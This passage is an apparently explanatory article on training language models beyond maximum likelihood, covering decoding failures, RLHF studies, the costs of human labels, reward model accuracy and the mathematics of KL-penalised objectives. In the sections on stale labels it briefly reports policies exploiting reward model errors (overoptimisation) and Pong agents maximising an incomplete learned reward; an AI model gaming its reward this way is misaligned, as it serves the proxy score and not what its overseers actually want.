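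The same thing happens in training. If the training text reads "Your infant should sleep on its back", the model's loss is 2.30 on "infant" and 0.51 on "back", so most of the loss comes from the choice of "infant" over a synonym. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as their first reason for looking beyond maximum likelihood. The problem mainly affects imperfect models, since a perfect predictor of accurate text would get both the facts and the synonyms right. An imperfect model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity wherever it reduces the loss most.

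### The most probable text

Searching for the most probable output can fail to produce better text, because the most probable text can be untypical of what people write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, the single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody will ever see 100 heads, because the mixed sequences are so numerous that together they account for nearly all the probability.

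Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model, continue 5,000 passages from the web. When they always took the most likely next token, 73.66% of the outputs ended in a loop, a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations to find a more probable whole, produced loops 28.94% of the time with 16 candidates. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over under beam search with 32 candidates. Each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable.

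Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies partly in language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so informative writing regularly departs from the most predictable word. Sampling from the model's full distribution avoided loops but produced incoherent text, including an invented animal called the "umidauda". Sampling only from the smallest set of tokens that together held 95% of the probability worked better. Loops fell to 0.36%, with no change to the model.

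Machine translation programs normally use an approximate search, so nobody had known what their most probable outputs were. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation contained no words at all. The score on a standard measure of overlap with human translations fell from 30.3 with approximate search to 2.1 with exact search. The approximate search had worked well only because it failed to find the model's most probable output. Every additional word lowers a translation's probability, and a long sentence has many acceptable translations that divide the probability among them, while there is only one empty translation. A stronger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

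In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. For another prompt, a continuation at −229 was gibberish. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples fell in the range where ratings declined, but searching for the highest-likelihood continuation leads directly to that range.

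*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) supports this with a test of how well a probability threshold separates correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. Raising the threshold improved the separation up to a log-probability of −2.5, made little difference between −2.5 and −1, and made the separation worse above −1. The paper concludes that probability is useful for discarding bad answers but is a poor objective to maximise, though some training methods use it as a reward.

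*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that human readers gave text produced by beam search the lowest average rating, 2.00 out of 5, against 3.26 for human text. The study also compared 300 of these ratings with the estimates of a detector that used a text's predictability and variety of wording to judge how likely it was to be machine-written. Text that looked more human to the detector was not reliably rated higher. The rank correlation was 0.097, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and it was not statistically significant. The study also found that common sampling methods would have excluded between 8% and 18% of the tokens people wrote. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, the excluded tokens were disproportionately the ones that carry content.

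Likelihood is a better measure of quality when a good output is simply an ordinary one. It is more useful for judging grammar than truth, because ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, while false ones can be probable. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a grammar correction score based on GPT-2's probabilities that reportedly matches human ratings better than older measures that compare the output with a reference correction.

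Models newer than GPT-2 also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning on competition mathematics problems. All of the models looped when they always or nearly always chose the most likely token. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of its responses and the largest in 37%. Another small model looped 30% of the time, while the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate looped only 4% of the time.

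A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have looped no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from nine others, it minimizes its loss by giving each of the ten a probability of 0.07. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is then the most likely step, and a program that always takes the most likely step will repeat it again and again. More random sampling breaks the loop but leaves the correct step at 0.07, which helps explain why the students' solutions stayed longer than the teacher's.

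### The 2020 summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether training on human judgments could do better than training on likelihood. They wrote that maximum likelihood penalizes unimportant errors and teaches the model to copy poor examples, that the model can drift away from its training text as it writes, and that searching for more probable outputs can produce repetition. They chose summaries for the test because the quality of a summary is hard to define without asking people.

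Their material came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary. The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would vary little. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style base models to predict the posters' summaries. Raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, written by people and by various models. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, which eventually numbered 64,832, and used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned models to write summaries that scored higher.

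Raters compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They preferred those of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on feedback 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times that size 43% of the time. A perfect imitator of the posters, sampling at random, would be preferred half the time, so the smaller model did better than perfect imitation would. The 6.7-billion-weight feedback model did better still, though its summaries were longer than the posters'. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated that raters would prefer its summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without the adjustment. Length explained about a third of the feedback model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

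Raters also gave the top score of 7 to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the posters' own. One post came from someone who had forgotten to give a manager a schedule and so had no shifts that week. The supervised model wrote that the person had "been scheduled for the wrong week", while the feedback model correctly wrote that the person was not scheduled. The two versions differ by a few words, but raters gave the first an overall score of 3 out of 7 and the second a 5.

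The researchers then tried the models on news articles, without any further training on news. They also tested base models that had received no fine-tuning, only a prompt containing examples of good summaries. Average ratings out of 7 were:

| Training | 1.3 billion weights | 6.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted with examples | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
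| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 |

The smaller feedback model did better than either of the larger models trained only on likelihood. Its summaries were somewhat longer than theirs, which probably helped.

The study also tested directly how well likelihood predicts human preferences. For pairs of summaries sampled from the same model, the researchers checked how often the summary a rater preferred also scored higher on several measures, including log-probability under the 6.7-billion-weight supervised model and the score from a reward model of the same size.

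| Source of the summaries | Another rater | Reward model | Log-probability | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 47.6% | 62.4% |

The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did. Log-probability helped somewhat in predicting choices between the weakest model's summaries, but did worse than chance on the feedback model's. One reason is that every extra token lowers a text's probability. Log-probability favoured the shorter summary in roughly two thirds to three quarters of pairs, while raters tended to prefer the longer one.

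The study shows that feedback beats imitating Reddit users, but it leaves open whether feedback beats imitating very good writers. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and a fair test would have required similar effort from people writing excellent summaries for a model to be fine-tuned on. The researchers couldn't afford that.

### Prompting and small sets of excellent examples

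The main objection to the case against likelihood starts from the fact that a language model learns the probability of a text given what came before it, so a developer can change what came before. The learned distribution includes rare and excellent text, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that such models produce "the average of the internet". It attributes bland output mostly to product choices such as cautious sampling, uniform prompts and later training that favours generic phrasing.

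A prompt can make a model give much better advice without changing the model or its likelihood objective. Suppose specialists wrote 10% of the web pages about infant sleep. Half of their pages begin with "Reviewed by a paediatrician", and so do 1% of the others. Among pages with that opening, the specialists' share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. A good predictor given that line in its prompt should therefore continue mostly as a specialist would. The method depends on the line being a reliable sign of quality in the training text, and on the developer knowing which line to use.

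Fine-tuning on a few excellent examples has a similar effect without the prompt. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-weight base model from Meta on only 1,000 prompts and answers, using the ordinary next-token loss and no reward model. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with users.

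Raters compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of leading systems from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The researchers also examined 50 answers more closely, rated half of them excellent, and found that 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, after training on 13 examples of that general kind.

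LIMA was trained without a reward model, but its training still relied on human evaluation. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of the 1,000 training examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. For each question they selected, they used the top answer, and only if it had a score of at least 10. They then filtered for length and style, and wrote 200 more answers themselves. In a test with a smaller model, training on filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a helpfulness rating half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than training on the same number of unfiltered ones. They also found that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't track the quality of LIMA's answers. They decided when to stop training by inspecting answers to 50 held-out prompts.

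Lin and colleagues designed a prompt that gets a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights, according to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

Later tests suggest that these methods teach the style of a good answer more reliably than its substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on the LIMA examples and compared it with models fine-tuned on the same number of examples from a specific task. On school mathematics problems, the LIMA version gave many wrong answers, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred its responses to those of the mathematics version more often than the reverse. This gap between what an AI judge prefers and what is correct casts some doubt on preference rates as evidence for small-sample training, and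 equally for training on feedback.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of later training is superficial. They isolated the part that only adjusts the final choice of token. Adding this part to a model without the full training reproduced a significant share of the effect, particularly in making outputs safer and less toxic, but not all of it.

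Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score. A prompt, a set of examples and a small change to the weights all count as parts of such a program, so their sizes can be compared. The tasks they tested included mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of them, programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, were enough to get strong results from models with 3 to 32 billion weights. But getting the best available performance from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After the usual later training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter was enough for the same performance.

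A few excellent examples or a good prompt can bring out much of what a base model can do, and extensive later training makes the rest far easier to reach. The measurements don't show that this training has to include a reward model. They also leave out the work of finding the short programs, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program. Someone who tries a hundred prompts and keeps the best ends up with a short program, but must judge a hundred sets of answers to find it.

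## Why people cannot grade every output during training

Finding a good prompt takes many judgments, and reinforcement learning takes far more, because every sampled answer needs a score before it can affect the policy. The training text is fixed, so it contains no scores for the policy's new answers. Even the votes on Stack Exchange only rate answers that its users wrote.

The premise that people cannot judge every output is therefore a claim about how many scores training uses and what each one would cost.

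### The cost of human grades

Suppose a training run samples 500,000 answers, and a person needs two minutes to read and grade each one. Grading them all takes about 16,700 hours, or about eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. At two minutes each, 30,000 comparisons between answers take 1,000 hours. If a reward model can learn from those comparisons to score all 500,000 answers, it cuts the human work by a factor of about 17.

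People would have to grade the answers while training was running, and the computers would stand idle while they read. This is because the policy changes after each batch of answers, and the next batch comes from the changed policy. Money alone doesn't rule out grading everything, since 40 people working full time could grade the 500,000 answers in about ten weeks. But if the developers then changed a setting and started again, people would have to grade the new run's answers too.

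For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings supplied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion weights. The policy then wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, in 500 batches of 512, and the reward model graded them instead of the contractors. At two minutes an answer, the 40 contractors would have needed about 26 minutes to grade each batch, or more than 200 hours each for the whole run.

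The contractors had already ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 answers to train the reward model, about as many as the policy wrote in one run. The reward model therefore saved them little or no reading on a single run, but a great deal over many runs. The researchers used the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, each with and without an extra term that preserved skills from pretraining. Six runs of that length produce about 1.5 million answers. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to choose between versions of their supervised models, and to judge a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3.

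Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights over those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

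Earlier work on game-playing agents saved more human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of what their agents did. For each Atari game, people made 5,500 comparisons between clips of one to two seconds, usually answering within three to five seconds. Together, the clips covered at most about six hours of play, whereas an agent needs thousands of hours to learn such a game well. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

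On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert.

Judging an answer about chemistry or a long piece of code takes more time and knowledge than judging a two-second clip. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 comparisons, labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. At least three people judged each pair, for a total of over 120,000 judgments. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers.

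Lambert's *Preference Data* puts a smaller commercial contract for preference labels at about $500,000 as of 2026, and says teams can spend millions. Simple judgments from crowd workers can be very cheap. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a price of one cent per comparison, though the comparisons were for an evaluation, not for training data.

### How one judgment affects many scores

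A reward model can score unread answers because its weights apply to every answer. Imagine a very simple one that detects only the number of unexplained technical terms in an answer, h, and multiplies it by a single weight w, which starts at zero. A rater compares two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old and prefers the one with no such terms to the one with four. Training on this comparison changes the weight by

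step size × (1 − p) × (h of the preferred answer − h of the other)

where p is the probability that the reward model had given to the rater's choice. With w at zero, both answers score zero and p is 0.5. If the step size is 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.5 × (0 − 4), or −0.2.

The reward model now subtracts 0.2 points for each unexplained term in any answer to any prompt. If one explanation of volcanoes has three such terms and another has none, they score −0.6 and 0, so the model predicts that a person would choose the plainer one 65% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. But it also subtracts 0.2 points per term from a reply to a rocket engineer, who doesn't need the terms explained.

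A real reward model has thousands of internal features and can learn that the right vocabulary depends on the reader, if the comparisons include some expert readers. The labour saved therefore depends on the reward model correctly scoring answers unlike those people labelled.

A reward model that judges familiar answers well may not judge unfamiliar ones well. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. The usual kind gave each answer a score, while the other was a language model that read both answers and wrote "A" or "B". On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the scoring model chose correctly 69.3% of the time and the other model 66.8%. On RewardBench, which uses pairs from other sources, the other model did better, with 80.0% against the scoring model's 74.1%.

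### How accurate reward models are

A reward model's accuracy on paired answers is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' judgments predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy. Their accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.6%, for contractors left out of the training.

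The accuracy of reward models varies a good deal by model and by subject. *DualEval* (2026) compared a proprietary reward model with a public one on pairs of outputs for which people had a clear favourite. On general prompts, the proprietary model predicted the favourite 74% of the time and the public one 60%. On mathematics, the figures were 88% and 71%.

Agreement between people varies just as much, so an accuracy figure means little without the agreement rate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites a rate of only about 63% for an early collection of dialogues from Anthropic. *IsoVRBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reward models that judge generated video. When the researchers had weakened one of two videos in a known way, people chose correctly 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the weakness. When people compared videos from three trained generators, they agreed only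 59% of the time. On the weakened videos, people did better than the best of nine reward models in every test, although in two tests the difference was within the margin of error.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of disagreement by using answers whose quality researchers can check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gave reward models one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1%. It picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time, but chose correctly only 66.3% of the time on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A year later, the best average in a comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026) was 85.0%.

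According to *OSReward* (2026), developers commonly treat around 90% accuracy as the working minimum for a reward model used in training. The benchmark covers AI agents that operate computers, and the best judge tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

However, high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well. Malik and colleagues found that training can go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language model, even if the reward model has an excellent benchmark score. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion weights that were about equally accurate. The same 8-billion-weight Llama model averaged 56.3 on 20 benchmarks when trained with the larger reward model and 52.7 when trained with the smaller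 one. A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the answers it has to score keep changing during training.

### Why labels go stale

In the example with technical terms, the policy soon learns to leave out unexplained terms. All its answers then get the same score, even if some are accurate and others are false. The old comparisons can't help, because they only taught the reward model about vocabulary. People would have to compare some of the new answers to teach the reward model to tell accurate ones from false ones.

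To test training without new labels, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the real goal, and agents that maximised its score behaved strangely. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore collected comparisons throughout training, roughly halving the rate each time the number of completed steps doubled.

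Developers of language models usually gather labels in rounds. They collect comparisons between the current policy's answers, update the reward model, train the policy further, and repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe this cycle, though most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies already trained with the reward model. According to Lambert, Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. He describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the hope that the labels are visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If a team can't train on a batch quickly, the labels may go out of date.

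The amount of human work therefore depends mostly on the number of rounds and the number of comparisons in each, and much less on how many answers the policy writes. Fewer rounds require less human work, but they give the policy more time to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called overoptimisation.

### Getting by with fewer human labels

One way to save labour is to ask people only about the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a crude approximation and say it would be better to estimate how much the reward model would learn from each answer. The models may also disagree because a pair is hard to judge, in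 which case a person's choice is not very informative. People answer fewer questions with this approach, but their answers still train a learned evaluator, and the approach needs that evaluator's uncertainty to select the questions.

Another way is to train the reward model on unlabelled text before it sees any human judgments. In the first stage of GRAM, a language model learns to write two different answers to each prompt, without being told which is better. In the second stage, it learns from labelled comparisons. After further training on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, GRAM was 75.6% accurate at judging summaries, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons.

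This makes the saving look larger than it was, because GRAM had already learned from a large general collection of labelled comparisons. A smaller experiment by Wang, Gan and colleagues separates the two effects. A reward model trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, with no first stage, reached only 56.5%. Adding a first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs raised this to 71.6%, or to 67.4% when those pairs included no summaries. The unlabelled pairs made each label much more useful, but they couldn't replace the labels because they don't show what people prefer. A successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), also uses unlabelled data to train a reward model to give reasons for its choices.

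Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, first trains a reward model on differences between language models. One model writes two continuations of a text and a different model writes a third. The reward model reads one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learns to score that model's other continuation higher than the third. The researchers used 3.6 trillion tokens written by 184 models and versions of models, and trained the larger reward model on 912 processors for 175 hours. At this point it could tell different models' writing apart but had no information about which writing people liked. Company staff then ranked three answers to each prompt in a set of 150,000 labelled examples.

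POLAR also needs a good reference answer for every prompt on which it trains a policy. Dou and colleagues tested how much each ingredient contributed, using a policy with 8 billion weights and reward models with 7 billion:

| How the policy was trained further | Average on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on the human rankings | 59.7 |
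| Reward model that also reads a reference answer | 60.8 |
| The same, with POLAR's first stage | 63.2 |

The first stage accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and the human rankings and reference answers account for the rest. Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone produced no gain, so in this experiment they helped only when a reward model used them to judge the policy's own answers. Like GRAM, POLAR keeps the learned evaluator but reduces how much of its training has to come from people.

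Users can also supply judgments. Many chat services have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they preferred. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from ordinary conversations with users, without any comparisons by paid annotators. These models matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests.

Live feedback challenges the premise more directly than the other methods, because a service with millions of users could in principle collect a rating for every answer in a training run the size of InstructGPT's. Without a reward model, though, the service would have to show users answers from a half-trained policy and wait for enough ratings before each of 500 updates. Training a reward model on the ratings avoids both problems, so in practice live feedback changes who supplies the ratings but still relies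 on a learned evaluator.

Live users may also be worse graders in one respect, because they always judge the answers to their own prompts. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers to it, since that person may favour answers that agree with them.

Finally, another language model can write the labels, which nearly eliminates the shortage of human time. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found high agreement between larger open models and human labels for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers who train a reward model on such labels have again changed only the source of the labels, and the reward model learns that source's faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that two well-known collections relied on GPT-4, which was only 86.0% accurate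 on RewardBench and tends to give higher ratings to its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

Developers can also skip the reward model and have the other language model score every answer directly, but that model is still a learned evaluator. A reward model may then be worth having just because it is cheaper to run. Wang, He and colleagues say that theirs approaches the accuracy of judges such as GPT-4o at a far lower cost per answer.

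In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they could have used the strongest language models available. Wang, Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that expert labels remain valuable. Lambert says nobody outside the leading companies knows how they divide the work between people and models.

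## How a score for a whole answer changes the choice of each token

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and a reward model scores the answer once it is finished. Training has to turn that single score into a change in the probability of every token in the answer, including the first.

### Reward minus a price for drifting

For a single prompt, the usual objective for a policy π is

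J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over the answers y that the policy writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the policy writes an answer ten times as often as the reference model does, the penalty is about 2.3β each time it writes that answer, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

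Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would cause it. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising a reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

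The objective has an exact solution. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, find it by putting both terms inside one average:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The products π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

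Substituting this into the objective leaves an identity that Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also uses:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π\*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

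Suppose a base model gets the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and can write only three answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Please explain the big bang" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B: "Astronauts landed a lunar module" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C: "Astronauts flew there in a rocket" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

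At β = 1, the factors exp(reward) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing by their total of 1.75 gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares each factor, so C's factor rises to 54.6 and C moves from last place to first.

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 and the KL divergence is 0.25, so the objective is 0.56. The unchanged reference model would have an objective of 0.35. A policy that always wrote C would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 3.0, so its objective would be −1.0.

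Adding 10 points to all three rewards would multiply every product and Z by the same factor. The probabilities would stay the same, so the arbitrary zero of a reward model's scale does not affect them.

### The base model as prior, the evaluator as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the probabilities before the evidence, and exp(reward/β) is the evidence. The prior odds of B against A are 0.25 to 0.70, or 0.36. The evidence multiplies these odds by 2.72, giving 0.97, the ratio of the updated probabilities, 0.39 and 0.40.

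Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 2.72 is also the odds that a rater would prefer B to A, since a one-point difference means B wins about 73 of 100 comparisons. At β = 1, the update therefore multiplies the model's odds by the rater's odds. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by the rater's odds twice. Developers choose β because the comparisons don't determine its right value, and a low value also magnifies the reward model's mistakes.

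On this reading, the reward model adjusts a distribution that next-token training has already made useful. If every answer had the same reward, the solution would be the reference model itself. The reward model would have a much harder task if the reference model gave every string of tokens the same probability, because it would have to pick out sensible answers from a vast amount of gibberish unlike anything its raters had read.

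Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it. A policy can go wrong because the reward poorly reflects what people want, or because training never gets close to the target π\*. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for the problem, because pure reward maximisation degrades the text and some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They admit that their account doesn't yet explain some experimental regularities, such as how reward grows as a policy drifts.

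### How the first word gets its new probability

Answers B and C both begin with "Astronauts". The reference model gives that word a probability of 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30. At β = 1 the new probability is 0.39 + 0.21, or 0.60. The reward model never scored the word alone, but the word's probability doubles because both answers that begin with it became more likely.

The improved policy still gets a token's probability by adding up the texts that continue from it, but each text's reference probability is first multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z. A value function expresses the effect as a single number for any partial answer s:

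V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

Here E means the average over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. After "Astronauts", the reference model continues to B with probability 0.83 and to C with probability 0.17. At β = 1, the average of 2.72 and 7.39, weighted by those probabilities, is 3.50, so V is log 3.50, or 1.25. Only A can follow "Please", so V is 0 there. Before the first word, V is log 1.75, or 0.56.

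The next-token rule, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, build on, is

π\*(token | s) = π_ref(token | s) × exp[ (V(s + token) − V(s)) / β ]

The rule raises the probability of "Astronauts" from 0.30 to 0.60 (0.30 × exp(1.25 − 0.56)) and lowers that of "Please" from 0.70 to 0.40 (0.70 × exp(−0.56)). After "Astronauts", it raises the probability of "flew" from 0.17 to 0.35. Applying the rule at every token reproduces the whole-answer solution exactly.

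The formula for V is this simple because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, contrast this with tasks such as robotics, where the effect of an action is unknown in advance. The value function covers the rest of the answer because the reward arrives at the end. With a reward for several turns of conversation, it would cover the remaining turns as well.

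*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes V as ranging from the average reward when β is very large to the highest possible reward when β is close to zero. The average reward after "Astronauts" is 1.17. Zhang shows that using average rewards in place of V in the next-token rule gives a different policy. In the example, "Astronauts" would get a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.60 at β = 1, and 0.82 instead of 0.87 at β = 0.5.

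The difference can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues describe a choice between a left branch that always earns 0.1 and a right branch where the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The left branch has the higher average reward, 0.10 compared with 0.05, but at β = 0.1 the right branch has a V of 0.70. A policy that goes right can also change its later choices, and the optimal policy would pick the rewarding answer there more than 99% of the time.

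### Choosing the best of several samples

Nobody can calculate π\* by listing every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so developers have to approximate it.

Best-of-N selection does not change the model's weights. The reference model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With four samples in the moon-landing example, all four are A with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The selected answer is B 57% of the time and C 19% of the time.

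This method doesn't score early tokens separately. "Astronauts" now opens 76% of the selected answers, but only because answers that begin with it get the highest score more often. Selection doesn't update the model, so the model has to write N answers again for the next prompt.

Researchers often use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N to estimate how far best-of-N drifts from the reference model. For four samples it gives 0.64, but the true KL divergence in the example is 0.46. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it can be far too high. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with N.

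Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward possible at each distance from the reference model in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They proved that the best possible gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.25 and 0.21, and the reward rises by their sum, 0.46.

They then tested models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on summaries and safety. Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 samples per prompt, came close to the limit at every distance. Two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short even after an extensive search for good settings. The comparison used the reward model's own scores, so it shows how efficiently each method raises the score but not which answers people would prefer.

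### Training the policy with a learned value function

Policy-gradient training changes the weights, so the computation for the search happens before the model goes into use. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and each token gets a number called an advantage. *TPPO* (2026) defines this as how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Training makes the token more likely in that context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

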